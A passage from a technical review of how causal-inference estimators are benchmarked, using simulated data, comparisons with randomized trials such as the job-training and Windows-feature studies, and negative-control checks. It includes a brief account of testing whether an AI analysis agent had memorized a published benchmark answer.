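Poinsot and colleagues accept the evidence of bias but argue that synthetic experiments are necessary, because only they provide reliable true effects and full control over the conditions. They object mainly to the order in which researchers have adopted the tools. Generators such as RealCause are themselves causal models, so they argue that researchers should test them on fully synthetic data, where the generators' errors are visible, before using them to judge other methods.

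Researchers who test estimators on simulated data should state five things: the causal models under study, the causal questions, the training data, the algorithm that generates the examples, and how often it generates each kind. Papers often leave out the last two, which can determine which method has the lower average error. Suppose method A has an error of 1 on linear problems and 4 on nonlinear ones, while method B has an error of 3 on both. A's average error is 1.6 if 80% of the examples are linear and 3.4 if 80% are nonlinear, so A beats B in the first case and loses in the second.

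Poinsot and colleagues also want tests in which a method's assumptions fail. They tried this on CausalNF, a neural network that estimates what would have happened to a given unit under another treatment. Its theory requires every variable to be a smooth, invertible function of its own noise. Breaking that requirement in one simulation barely affected accuracy. In another, they trained CausalNF on two simulated worlds that produce identical data but differ in what would have happened under another treatment. Its estimates always matched the same world, so its error was large whenever the other was true. No method could have distinguished the two worlds from the data, but the experiment showed which way CausalNF errs.

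In *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) turned these principles into software. The user specifies a "Space of Interest", which sets, for example, the number of variables, whether the relations between them are linear, the share of hidden variables and the sample size. The program then draws random causal models from this space, generates data and questions from each, and calculates the true answers. For one class of models with discrete variables, they prove that every dataset in the space has some chance of appearing. But the chances aren't equal, and some kinds of model, such as linear ones, rarely appear unless the user asks for them.

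One demonstration compared four neural methods' estimates of average treatment effects. Each space of causal models contained 500 random models with 15 to 20 variables, and each model generated 1,000 records and five questions.

| Method | Mean squared error, linear relations | Mean squared error, small neural networks as relations |
|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.153 | 0.028 |
| VACA | 0.421 | 0.009 |
| NCM | 0.462 | 0.011 |
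| CausalNF | 0.463 | 0.016 |

DCM is the best method in the first column and the worst in the second. Its largest error in the first column was 34, so someone who needs to avoid rare large errors might still reject it. VACA failed to run properly in 53% of the linear cases, which its mean error doesn't show. Panayiotou and colleagues warn that results may not transfer to real settings, because the user has to guess which space a real problem belongs to.

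### Simulated truth and observable scores

Panagopoulos tested whether models chosen using simulated true effects also do well on scores that don't require them. The study compared 19 estimators on 117 benchmark instances, of which 112 were semi-synthetic: 100 runs of IHDP, ten datasets from the 2016 competition, Twins, and a version of the advertising dataset Criteo with simulated outcomes. The other five were real datasets, including the original Criteo data with nearly 14 million records.

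Three scores used the simulated truth: the root-mean-squared error in τ(x), the error in the ATE, and the value of treating everyone with a positive predicted effect. The other three were ranking measures that need only recorded outcomes: the Qini coefficient, AUTOC, and the difference in mean outcomes between treated and untreated units in the top fifth by predicted effect. On the semi-synthetic data, DragonNet, a neural network that also predicts treatment, ranked best on root-mean-squared error. An X-learner with boosted trees ranked best on the other two truth-based scores. An X-learner uses outcome models to fill in each unit's missing outcome, then models the resulting effects. The table shows where these two models ranked among the 19, averaged over datasets.

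| Ranking measure | Model with lowest error in τ(x) | Model with best ATE or treatment value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the top fifth | 13 | 8.3 |
| Qini coefficient | 12.3 | 6.7 |
| AUTOC | 10.3 | 7.5 |

A model picked at random would have an average rank of 10, so DragonNet did worse than random choice. However, its results on IHDP are inconsistent. A treatment rule loses value only where the predicted effect has the wrong sign, and the loss for that unit is never larger than the error in its predicted effect. DragonNet's average error on IHDP is 0.65, so its treatment value should be at most about 0.65 below that of any other model. Its reported value is 10.37, while that of a T-learner with boosted trees is 17.14. DragonNet's scores must cover different runs or use a different scale, so the first column of the table is doubtful.

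A second analysis compared whole rankings and depends much less on one model. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. Across 111 semi-synthetic instances, the ranking measures had an average tau of 0.355 with one another and 0.256 with the truth-based scores. Panagopoulos reports that the gap is statistically significant (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶), but it is small. Ignoring ties, two ranking measures order about 68% of pairs the same way, while a ranking measure and a truth-based score agree on about 63%. Since 100 of the 111 instances are IHDP runs on the same 747 children, the result mostly describes IHDP.

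This disagreement can't show that the simulations are unrealistic, because both kinds of score use the same simulated data. Some disagreement is expected, since a model can rank patients correctly and still predict effects of the wrong size. The ranking measures also have problems on these datasets. Panagopoulos calculates them from raw differences between treated and untreated units, which are unbiased only if treatment was random, and in IHDP and the 2016 competition it wasn't. The measures are also noisy, because with the usual split an IHDP test set has 75 children, so the top fifth has 15, of whom only about three are treated.

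The second main finding is that rankings didn't transfer from semi-synthetic to real datasets, even when Panagopoulos used the same observable scores on both. X-learners and DragonNet had the best average ranks on the semi-synthetic data, while DR-learners, which fit a model to doubly robust scores, and R-learners, which minimize the R-loss, had the best average ranks on the real data. The simulations could be wrong, but noise and differences between datasets could produce the same result. In one real dataset, an e-mail advertising trial, the effect in the top fifth ranges only from 0.07 to 0.10 across the 19 models. The real datasets don't agree on a best model either, so an analyst would need to know how well rankings transfer between real datasets before blaming the simulations.

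Criteo gives a cleaner test because its real and semi-synthetic versions share the same covariates and treatments. Panagopoulos compared truth-based scores on the semi-synthetic version with observable scores on the real one for six models and found partial agreement, but that comparison changes the outcomes and the scores together. With the score held fixed, the detailed results show that the simulated outcomes changed which models looked good. An S-learner with linear or logistic regression is second of the six on the real outcomes, where the effect in its top-ranked fifth of people is 99% of the best model's. On the simulated outcomes it is last, at 26%. The likely reason is that linear regression without interaction terms predicts the same effect for everyone, so it can't rank people. Logistic regression, which suits the real yes-or-no outcome, lets the effect vary with a person's baseline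 chance of buying.

### Judging models that learned from simulations

Causal foundation models are neural networks that estimate effects on a new dataset without further training. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) explain in *Causal Foundation Models* that the developer draws a random causal model, generates a dataset of the kind an analyst would have, simulates interventions to get the true effects, and trains the network to predict those effects from the dataset. Real data can't replace the simulations because they don't include the true effects, which are needed for both training and validation.

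Stith and colleagues compared three such models with conventional estimators on RealCause data based on a job training study. The analyses used either 16,177 records (CPS) or 2,675 (PSID), with ten generated versions of each. The conventional estimators were tuned extensively by automatic methods. The error in τ(x) is in thousands of dollars of earnings, and the error in the ATE is a fraction of the true ATE.

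| Method | Error in τ(x), CPS | Error in τ(x), PSID | Error in ATE, CPS | Error in ATE, PSID | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 8.97 | 14.00 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 s |
| Do-PFN | 11.96 | 20.20 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 12.34 | 22.27 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 s |
| T-learner | 9.04 | 13.65 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 s |
| S-learner | 12.45 | 20.61 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 901 s |

CausalPFN was about as accurate as the tuned T-learner and about 100 times faster. Do-PFN and CausalFM predicted effects close to zero, recovering about 5% to 12% of the average effect. Stith and colleagues interpret this as systematic shrinkage because the errors barely changed between datasets.

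These scores measure skill at estimation, but they also depend on how closely the benchmark resembles a model's training data. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) attribute CausalPFN's lead on RealCause benchmarks to training data that closely mimic the way RealCause generates data. They were comparing CausalPFN with their own model, but the size of the gap fits their explanation. On IHDP, CausalPFN's error was 0.58, against 5.86 for CausalFM and 6.07 for Do-PFN. CausalPFN's training data and RealCause's data are both entirely unconfounded. This can't fully explain the gap, because the version of CausalFM tested also assumes unconfoundedness, but it does mean that a good RealCause score is no evidence of how CausalPFN would perform on records with hidden confounding.

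RealCause also draws a unit's two potential outcomes independently of each other, as *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) points out. Suppose each outcome varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 3. Individual effects then have a standard deviation of 4.2 if the outcomes are independent, and 0 if they move together perfectly. This choice doesn't affect τ(x), but it matters for some foundation models that also predict the spread of individual effects. A model that assumes independence would look well calibrated on RealCause, and real records couldn't be used to check that assumption. The *Joint Learning* study therefore adds Twins and two synthetic benchmarks with dependent outcomes.

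The best estimator also varies across benchmarks. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compared several types of estimator built on the same pretrained prediction model, TabPFN-v3.5. The X-learner was best on the 2016 competition data, the DR-learner on both job training datasets, and the S-learner on three real datasets in which the true effect was zero.

### A simulation matched to one's own study

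Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, warn that a field that relies on a few benchmarks can adapt its methods to the quirks of those benchmarks. They describe simulations tailored to a single study as promising but underused, and compare them to the power calculations researchers make before an experiment. Such a simulation tests the estimators on the analyst's own covariates, sample size and overlap. The steps below combine this idea with advice from Curth and colleagues and Poinsot and colleagues.

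1. Decide on the target, the settings and the range of plausible effects before running anything, ideally with someone who knows the subject. Otherwise it is easy to keep the settings in which a favourite estimator wins.
2. Take the untreated records and keep their real covariates and outcomes, using the outcomes as Y(0). This preserves the noise and odd distributions that formulas tend to miss. If there are too few untreated records, fit an outcome model and generate Y(0) from it.
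3. Choose a function τ(x) and set Y(1) = Y(0) + τ(x). Include no effect, a constant effect, and effects that vary with covariates.
4. Fit a propensity model to the full study and use it to draw a simulated treatment for each record. Hide the other outcome.
5. Run the whole analysis, including tuning, on several hundred simulated datasets. Record the bias, the root-mean-squared error, the share of intervals that contain the truth, and any failures to run. With 500 datasets, a share near 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point.
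6. Change one feature at a time, such as the overlap, the sample size or the complexity of τ(x). Report each setting separately, because an average depends on the mix of settings.
7. Repeat the exercise with a different kind of propensity or outcome model as the generator. If boosted trees generated the data, estimators that use boosted trees have an advantage.

Simulation can show that an estimator fails under conditions much like those of the study, which is a good reason not to use it. Passing shows only that the estimator works if the simulator's assumptions hold. Step 4 draws treatment from the recorded covariates, so the simulated data are unconfounded even if the real study is not. Hiding an important covariate from the estimators shows how much bias omitting such a variable would cause, but not whether a similar variable is missing from the real records.

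Fitted models can also make the simulated problem easier than the real one. In the earlier example with a million narrow bins, the drug did nothing, but a learner that missed the pattern would model the records as a coin-toss trial with an effect of 0.64. In a simulator built from that learner's estimates, the true effect would be 0.64, and the doubly robust estimator would recover it almost perfectly in every simulated dataset. The estimator would therefore pass the test even though its estimate on the real records would be wrong by 0.64.

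## Comparing nonrandomized estimates with randomized trials

A randomized trial provides an unbiased estimate of a real effect, whereas a simulation uses an effect that the analyst made up. Researchers can therefore use a trial to test how well an estimator works on nonrandomized data. The economist Robert LaLonde started this line of research in 1986 with data on job training.

### The design

The comparison takes five steps.

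1. Take a completed trial and subtract the mean outcome of its control group from that of its treated group. This is the benchmark.
2. Set the control group aside.
3. Find outsiders who never had the treatment, for instance in a national survey or in tax records, and whose records contain the same covariates.
4. Give the estimator the treated group and the outsiders, and let it adjust for the covariates.
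5. Compare its estimate with the benchmark.

The target is usually the average effect among treated units, because the outsiders may include many people whom nobody would treat.

Suppose the treated patients in a trial average 12 points and the controls average 10, so the benchmark effect is 2. Using data from patients outside the trial, the estimator predicts that the treated patients would have averaged 9.5 without the drug, so it estimates an effect of 2.5. Both estimates use the same treated patients, so the error of 0.5 is the control mean of 10 minus the prediction of 9.5. The control mean thus stands in for the treated group's unobserved mean of Y(0). An analyst can also run the estimator with the controls in place of the treated group, and the correct estimate is then zero because the controls did not receive the drug.

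### Job training since 1986

LaLonde used the National Supported Work demonstration, a randomized program of the 1970s that offered subsidized jobs and training to Americans who had great difficulty finding work. *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons* (Cerqua, 2026) describes how LaLonde replaced the control group with respondents to large household surveys. The usual estimators then often failed to reproduce the experimental result. Their estimates depended heavily on how the analyst specified the model, and some had the wrong sign.

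Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reanalyzed the data in 1999, controlling for a second year of earlier earnings and stressing the need to compare trainees only with similar outsiders. In their version of the data, training raised 1978 earnings by $1,794 on average. The outsiders come from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) report in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* that the trainees earned $15,205 less than the PSID group and $8,498 less than the CPS group. Overlap is poor because few survey respondents resembled the trainees.

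Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu re-analysed the data in 2025. They kept people whose estimated chance of being a trainee was between 10% and 90% for the CPS comparison, and between 20% and 80% for the PSID comparison. They then matched one outsider to each trainee. Young and Dillon's *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) repeats the analysis with slightly wider limits and reaches the same conclusions. The table shows their estimates after this trimming.

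| | CPS outsiders | PSID outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference, before trimming | −$8,498 | −$15,205 |
| Doubly robust, weighting and outcome modelling | $1,100 to $2,400 | about $1,000 |
| Propensity score matching | also in that range | about −$1,300 |
| Trial benchmark | $1,761 | $1,775 |

The benchmarks differ slightly from $1,794, probably because trimming also removes some trainees. All four CPS estimates fall within the benchmark's confidence interval, but that interval is wide enough to include both $1,100 and $2,400. The intervals around the three positive PSID estimates contain the benchmark mainly because they are wide too.

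### An AI agent that may have read the answer

The $1,794 figure appears throughout the literature, so it may be in an AI model's training data. Chou and colleagues faced this problem when they tested their causal analysis software, in which an AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) runs a fixed template of estimates and diagnostic checks, then reviews the result in a second role as critic.

Chou and colleagues disguised the job-training data by resampling the records, renaming the columns, and shifting the trainees' earnings so that the true effect moved by up to twice its original size in either direction. A model that repeated the published answer would return about $1,794 whatever the shift, while one that analysed the data perfectly would move its estimate by one dollar for every dollar of shift. When the model received the data in its prompt, its estimates moved by about 80 cents per dollar of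 shift and almost never landed very close to $1,794.

On 20 disguised samples per survey, the full template had a median error of 19% of the true effect with the CPS outsiders and 52% with the PSID outsiders. When the same model wrote its own analysis code, its error was often larger than the true effect, even when it was told to use double machine learning. The critic did not certify the PSID estimate in 19 of the 20 samples because of poor overlap.

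Disguising the data doesn't change what a method's designers knew. Anyone who develops an estimator on this dataset can see how close each version comes to $1,794. Cerqua, for instance, tried several ways of choosing comparison groups and found one whose estimate was particularly close to the benchmark. The closest of several estimates may be close by chance. In the same study, comparison groups with better covariate balance did not necessarily give estimates closer to the benchmark.

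### One software release, two outcomes

Young and Dillon had a larger and cleaner dataset. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices. Other users could turn the feature on themselves, and had done so on 4.5% of the devices in a second sample. Each sample contained more than 400,000 devices, and both had the same covariates, such as hours of use, region and manufacturer.

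Young and Dillon first looked at a general measure of device performance. The table gives the feature's estimated effect in the experiment and in the opt-in sample. Trimming removed 32% of the opt-in sample, nearly all of it devices with a very low estimated chance of having the feature.

| | Experiment, all devices | Opt-in, all devices | Experiment, trimmed | Opt-in, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
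| Raw difference in means | 0.433 | 1.208 | 0.309 | 0.552 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.205 | 0.247 | 0.210 | 0.206 |

After trimming, the opt-in estimate was 0.206, almost equal to the benchmark of 0.210. This agreement depended on the quality of the nuisance models. With few exceptions, models that predicted held-out records better gave final estimates closer to the benchmark. A random forest with default settings gave an estimate of −55 because some of its weights were extremely large. These results from real data support tuning nuisance models by their test error.

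But the benchmark has a weakness. In a randomized experiment of this size, adjusting for covariates should barely change the estimate, but here it cut the effect from 0.433 to 0.205. Rarely used devices made up 11.5% of the treated group and 15.2% of the control group, a gap of about eleven standard errors. Young and Dillon consider the groups balanced by the usual rule of thumb, which ignores sample size. Something besides random assignment seems to have influenced which devices ran the feature, perhaps because a device that is rarely on is less likely to receive an update. The benchmark therefore relies on the same covariates as the estimate it is supposed to check, and comparing the two would not reveal a hidden variable that biased both in the same direction.

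The second outcome was the one the feature was meant to change. In the experiment, the feature lowered the probability of this outcome by 43 percentage points. In the opt-in data, every method estimated a drop of about 54 points, nearly the same as the raw gap. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder, because the covariates barely predict which opted-in devices had the outcome.

Untreated devices had the outcome 98.6% of the time in both samples, so the discrepancy comes from the treated devices, which had it 60% of the time in the experiment and 45% of the time in the opt-in sample. Another explanation that fits these numbers is that people who chose the feature were affected more strongly by it, or had used it for longer, since it had been available for months. In that case, the 54-point estimate could be roughly right for them, even though it is wrong for devices in general.

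The opt-in data did rank the groups of devices correctly. The group with the largest drop in the experiment, 46 points, also had the largest estimated drop in the opt-in data, 56 points. The group with the smallest drop had 23 points in the experiment and 41 in the opt-in data. A company could have used this ranking to decide whom to target first, but could not have relied on the estimated sizes of the effects.

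### Thirty-seven training programs

A single comparison can't show how large an estimator's bias usually is. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, made 37 comparisons using trials of American training and employment programs from 2000 to 2019. They had tax records for 327 million people, including up to five years of earnings and employment before each program, and data on industry, family and neighbourhood. For each trial, they fitted boosted trees to the records of people who never took part, predicted what the participants would have earned without the program, and applied a doubly robust correction with cross-fitting. They never used the trials' control groups to fit or tune a model. The outcome was mean annual earnings two to five years after enrolment.

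In three of the trials, the estimates were as follows, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Program | Trial estimate | Estimate from tax records |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up United, for young adults | $9,627 (891) | $10,116 (636) |
| Per Scholas, IT training | $8,747 (2,477) | $8,497 (1,743) |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience | $2,004 (803) | $1,913 (619) |

Across all 37 trials, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation is high largely because the trial estimates vary so widely across programs, from −$1,188 to $27,303. A joint test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the tax-record estimates are unbiased.

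Chetty and colleagues therefore estimated the size of the bias. The root mean square gap between the two estimates was $2,333, but part of that is sampling noise in the control groups ($1,366) and in the predictions ($795). They subtracted the noise in squares:

√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ 1,717.

A typical estimate from the tax records is thus biased by about $1,700. Including sampling error, its total error is $2,257 for the participants in these trials, compared with $2,126 for the trials themselves. Programs have more participants to study outside trials, and Chetty and colleagues calculate that the larger samples would lower the method's total error to $2,073. On that basis they call the method as accurate as a trial. Chetty leads an organization that uses the method to invest in training programs.

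The margin of error is 1.96 × $2,073, or about $4,060. That is narrow enough to distinguish programs whose effects differ as widely as these do, but not to distinguish an estimate of $2,000, as in Los Angeles, from zero. The margin also assumes that the bias for a new program comes from the same distribution as the bias in the 37 trials. When Chetty and colleagues left out the welfare-to-work and subsidized-job programs, the estimated bias fell to zero, so its size depends on the type of program. Nine of the 37 trials are sites of a single Year Up United evaluation, so there are fewer than 37 independent comparisons.

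To find out why LaLonde's estimates were so much worse, Chetty and colleagues applied a regression like his to all 37 trials and then improved it in stages. The table shows the typical bias after subtracting noise.

| Covariates | Linear regression, survey-sized sample | Linear regression, population-scale sample | Double machine learning, population-scale sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to LaLonde's | $4,485 | $3,746 | $3,279 |
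| All | $3,365 | $2,698 | $1,717 |

No single change was enough, but work history was the most useful group of covariates. A model using only work history had a typical bias of $3,822, compared with $10,603 for one using only demographics. The old survey data record at most two years of earlier earnings, which may explain why Imbens and Xu saw little gain from using double machine learning on them.

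Nonrandomized estimates have performed poorly in other fields. Chetty and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gordon and co-authors, who compared double machine learning with large randomized trials of Facebook ads and found substantial bias. Facebook decided who saw an ad partly by using bidding information that the researchers didn't have. Gordon and co-authors called this a "data problem" and thought the estimates would probably have been unbiased with the bidding records. Tax records come closer to containing the reasons people enrol in training, such as a history of low earnings.

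### Reading a match or a miss

Even when a nonrandomized estimate matches a randomized benchmark, sampling error in the benchmark can hide a large bias. In the trimmed software data, the estimates of 0.206 and 0.210 have standard errors of 0.056 and 0.077. If the two samples are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.095, so the data are compatible with a bias anywhere between about −0.19 and 0.18, when the estimated effect is only about 0.21.

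Noise also makes estimates differ from trial results. In the 37 training trials, even an unbiased estimator would typically have differed from the trial result by about $1,580. One in twenty unbiased comparisons shows a statistically significant difference by chance.

A real discrepancy may come from a difference between populations or treatments, as with the opt-in users. Trial results can also become outdated. The trial of Year Up United covered people who enrolled in 2013 and 2014, but estimates from tax records put the effect two years after enrolment at $5,198 for 2007 entrants and $12,000 for 2017 entrants. If those estimates are roughly right, a comparison between the old trial and a study of recent entrants would show a gap even with perfect methods.

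A match for one outcome doesn't guarantee a match for another. The two software outcomes came from the same devices, with the same covariates and methods, and only one matched. In the training study, the accuracy of the predictions varied by year. Many adults enrol because they have just lost a job, which earlier records can't predict, so the models overestimated what participants would have earned in the year of enrolment. The loss was usually temporary, and the predictions were close again in the following years. An analyst who had studied only the first year would have judged the same method much less favourably.

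### Why a trial can refute a CATE estimate but not confirm it

All these benchmarks are averages. Fawkes and colleagues prove that no trial, however large, can confirm an estimate τ̂(x) for every kind of patient without further assumptions if a covariate such as exact age varies continuously.

Suppose a hospital has estimated τ̂(x) from its ordinary records and wants evidence from a trial that τ̂(x) is within 1 point of τ(x) for almost every patient. The hospital must then reject the hypothesis that the estimate is off by more than 1 point for some group with a positive share of patients, however small. Drug makers face a similar task when they have to show that a generic drug works almost as well as the original. By the theorem, a test that wrongly confirms a bad estimate at most 5% of the time will also confirm a perfect estimate at most 5% of the time, so the hospital would do as well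 to ignore the trial and confirm the estimate at random 5% of the time.

The proof starts with a population in which τ̂(x) is exactly right and adds a narrow spike to the drug's effect. In an age range that contains one patient in a million, the effect is changed to the largest value the outcome scale allows. The estimate is now badly wrong for those patients, so the test may confirm it at most 5% of the time. But 99.9% of trials with 1,000 patients contain nobody in the range, and their records look exactly as they would without the spike. The test can therefore confirm the perfect estimate at most 5.1% of the time. Since the range can be as narrow as we like, the limit is 5%. A bigger trial doesn't help, because a narrower spike exists for every sample size. Fawkes and colleagues build the spike slightly differently, by mixing in a small share of extra patients concentrated in the range.

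Refuting an estimate is easier than confirming one. If τ̂(x) is 6 for all severe patients and a large trial finds an average gain of 3 among them, the hospital can reject the estimate. But every such test misses some bad estimates, including those that are wrong only in a narrow range of x. For the same reason, a trial can show that hidden confounding in the observational data has at least a certain strength, but it can't set a useful upper limit on that strength.

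With bounded outcomes, the average effect in the trial's own population doesn't have this problem. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, an individual effect lies between −1 and 1, so changing the effect for one patient in a million moves the average by at most two millionths. A spike wide enough to move the average noticeably would show up among the trial's patients. With 10,000 patients assigned by coin toss, the inequality behind the earlier fixed-sample interval puts the trial's estimate within about 0.054 of its population's average effect at least 95% of the time. If an observational study estimates this average at 0.20 and the trial gives 0.21, the hospital can be 95% confident that the observational estimate is off by no more than 0.064. This holds only for patients like those in the trial, and an age range that is rare there could be common among the patients the hospital wants to treat.

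Confirming τ̂(x) for everyone requires an assumption that rules out spikes in its error. Fawkes and colleagues assume that the error is a draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can be restricted to smooth ones. Intervals around the corrected estimate can then cover the true effect for all patients at once with high probability. In a simulation with ten covariates and 1,000 trial records that satisfied this assumption, the method's ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only 79% of the time, compared with 30% for a comparable existing method.

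### Testing a CATE estimate group by group

*Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (Cui and Yang, 2026) gives a practical test for refuting an estimate τ̂. The analyst sorts the trial's patients into K groups, for instance by the propensity score estimated from the observational data. In each group, the analyst subtracts the average prediction of τ̂ from the trial's difference in means and divides by the standard error of that difference. If the estimate is sound, the sum of the squared results approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom.

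Suppose τ̂ predicts an effect of 1 for mild patients and 3 for severe ones. The trial finds 1.4 in the mild group, with a standard error of 0.4, and 1.8 in the severe group, with a standard error of 0.5. The standardized gaps are 1 and −2.4, so the sum of squares is 6.76. With two degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.034, so the analyst would reject the estimate at the 5% level. Cui and Yang also offer a version that uses only the largest gap. This version is better at finding an error confined to one group.

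The test cannot detect errors that cancel out within a group, so the choice of groups matters. In one simulation, the observational analysis omitted a confounder that the trial had recorded. The test rejected the bad estimate most often when the groups were based on that confounder.

The observational study also has to be much larger than the trial, because the test doesn't account for ordinary sampling error in τ̂. If the trial is precise enough to detect that error, the test will reject a sound estimate. For a simple model with a correct formula, the number of trial patients must in theory be small compared with m^(7/9), where m is the number of observational records. With 10,000 records, the trial must therefore have far fewer than about 1,300 patients. For a flexible learner whose error shrinks like m^(−1/4), it must have far fewer than about 36. Both figures ignore constants, so they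 are only rough guides. In one simulation without hidden confounding, with 500 observational records and 120 trial patients, the test rejected estimates from boosted trees about 20% of the time. The true effect was linear, and the test rejected lasso estimates at close to the intended 5%.

A rejection can mean that an unrecorded variable influenced treatment or that the learner fitted the data poorly. To separate the two, Cui and Yang run the same test on held-out observational records, checking whether τ̂ reproduces the observed difference between treated and untreated patients in each group. If τ̂ passes this test but fails against the trial, they attribute the failure to hidden confounding. If it fails both, the fit is poor and there may also be hidden confounding.

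The diagnosis may be wrong, because passing the second test may only mean that there were too few held-out records to detect a poor fit. It also assumes that the drug works equally well in both populations for patients with the same characteristics. If the trial's patients took their pills more consistently, the pattern would look just like hidden confounding.

### Cross-validation with held-out trial data

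Instead of asking whether an observational estimate is right, an analyst can ask whether it makes a trial's estimate more accurate. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, combine the two sources with a weight λ between 0 and 1. When the unknown quantity is the mean untreated outcome in the trial's population, the estimate is

θ̂(λ) = (1 − λ) × (trial control mean) + λ × (outsider mean).

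To choose λ, they split the trial into folds. For each candidate value, they compute θ̂(λ) from all but one fold plus all the data from outside the trial, square its difference from the mean of the held-out fold, and average the squared differences over the folds. The held-out fold is a randomized sample, so its mean can serve as the unbiased benchmark that Rothenhäusler's split-sample check requires. On average, the most accurate combination therefore has the smallest squared difference.

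Suppose the trial has 100 controls and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, so the control mean has a variance of 1. The outside controls are so numerous that their mean has practically no sampling error, but it is biased by 0.5. The weight on the outside mean that minimizes mean squared error is then 0.8, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.2. If the bias is 3, the best weight is 0.1 and the error falls only to 0.9. With 10,000 trial controls and a bias of 0.5, the best weight is about 0.04. A low weight can therefore mean either that the outside controls are badly biased or that the trial is already precise.

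Yang and colleagues applied the method to the job-training data. Without covariates, it almost always gave the survey respondents a weight of zero. With a linear adjustment for covariates, the weight averaged 0.77 over many random splits, but it varied between them because a held-out fold gives a noisy estimate. They also prove that the error of the combined estimate shrinks at the usual rate as the trial grows, however biased the outside data are. This doesn't guarantee that the combined estimate is more accurate than the trial alone at any given trial size.

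With covariates, Yang and colleagues fit one model to the randomized and nonrandomized data together and compare its treatment effect with an estimate from the held-out fold of the trial. This check requires a trial and can test the average effect only for that trial's population.

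## Checks where the true effect is known to be zero, and sensitivity to hidden confounding

Few analysts have a trial to compare with their estimate, but most can find a comparison in their own data where the treatment could not have affected the outcome. The true effect there is zero for every person. That zero serves as the label that effect estimates otherwise lack, so the estimate itself is the error. Epidemiologists call such comparisons negative controls. Economists and political scientists usually call them placebo tests, although *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2025) notes that authors use the term differently.

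### A made-up treatment

The easiest check uses an invented treatment, whose true effect is zero. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, a roadmap for health research, call this a global null analysis. The analyst tosses a coin for each patient, labels heads "treated", leaves the outcomes unchanged and runs the whole analysis, including tuning. Over 500 repetitions with new coin tosses, about 475 of the 95% intervals should contain zero, and a model of τ(x) should predict roughly zero for every patient.

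A coin toss can expose faults in the estimation, such as the overconfident intervals that TabPFN gave without cross-fitting. It can't expose confounding, because nothing influences a coin. In the three worlds where 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients recover, half of all patients recover, so the coin's two groups recover at the same average rate. The check passes in all three, although the estimate of the real drug's effect is wrong in two. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about nutrition research, where other foods are probably good controls but the last digit of a person's zip code is not.

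A more realistic version simulates data matched to one's own study, with the effect set to zero. This also tests the adjustment for recorded covariates, but it still can't reveal hidden confounding.

### An outcome from before the treatment

A drug that patients start in March can't change their blood tests in February. If the analysis finds an "effect" on the February test, the treated and untreated patients already differed in ways that the adjustment missed. This check can reveal hidden confounding, because a trait that influences the outcome in April probably influenced the test in February too.

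The February test can't stay among the covariates during the check, since an estimator that adjusts for a variable will find no effect on it. Removing it means the check uses a weaker adjustment than the real analysis. Anticipation can also cause a false alarm, for example if patients change their diet because they know they will start the drug.

The same idea is common in difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in the outcome in the treated group with the change in the untreated group. They assume parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Analysts with data from several periods before the treatment can check whether the trends were parallel then. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (Bach, Klaassen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a plausibility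 check because the trends could still diverge later for reasons unrelated to the treatment. Small studies often miss earlier differences in trends, and researchers who analyse only the datasets that pass introduce selection bias.

### Scoring estimators on three trials

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* scores estimators of τ(x) on outcomes measured before treatment. Treatment cannot affect these outcomes, so τ(x) is zero for everybody and a model's mean squared error is the average of its squared predictions. The data come from three randomized trials. In ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs, the outcome is patients' CD4 immune cell count before treatment. The other two trials, in Pennsylvania and Illinois, offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, and the outcome is their earnings before the offer.

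The table compares these errors with the typical error on the RealCause version of the job-training data that uses the PSID comparison group. The S-, X- and DR-learners all use TabPFN-v3.5 for their predictions. CFRNet is a neural network that predicts both potential outcomes.

| Method | ACTG 175 (true effect 0) | Pennsylvania (true effect 0) | Illinois (true effect 0) | Typical error, simulated job-training effects |
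|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-learner | 0.0008 | 0.0015 | 0.0062 | $20,400 |
| CausalFM | 0.0053 | 0.0023 | 0.0016 | $20,600 |
| CausalPFN | 0.0146 | 0.0166 | 0.0051 | $6,600 |
| DR-learner | 0.0159 | 0.0247 | 0.0153 | $6,500 |
| X-learner | 0.0232 | 0.0237 | 0.0213 | $21,400 |
| CFRNet | 0.0660 | 0.1094 | 0.0167 | $4,300 |

The S-learner and CausalFM did best on the tests with no effect but were among the worst where effects were large, while CFRNet showed the opposite pattern. A model that always predicts zero would get a perfect score on all three trials, so shrinking predictions towards zero improves a method's score on these tests. An S-learner can do this because the treatment is only one of its many inputs. Tjandra and colleagues warn that techniques for simplifying outcome models can hide real effects. CausalFM also predicted effects close to zero in the comparison by Stith and colleagues.

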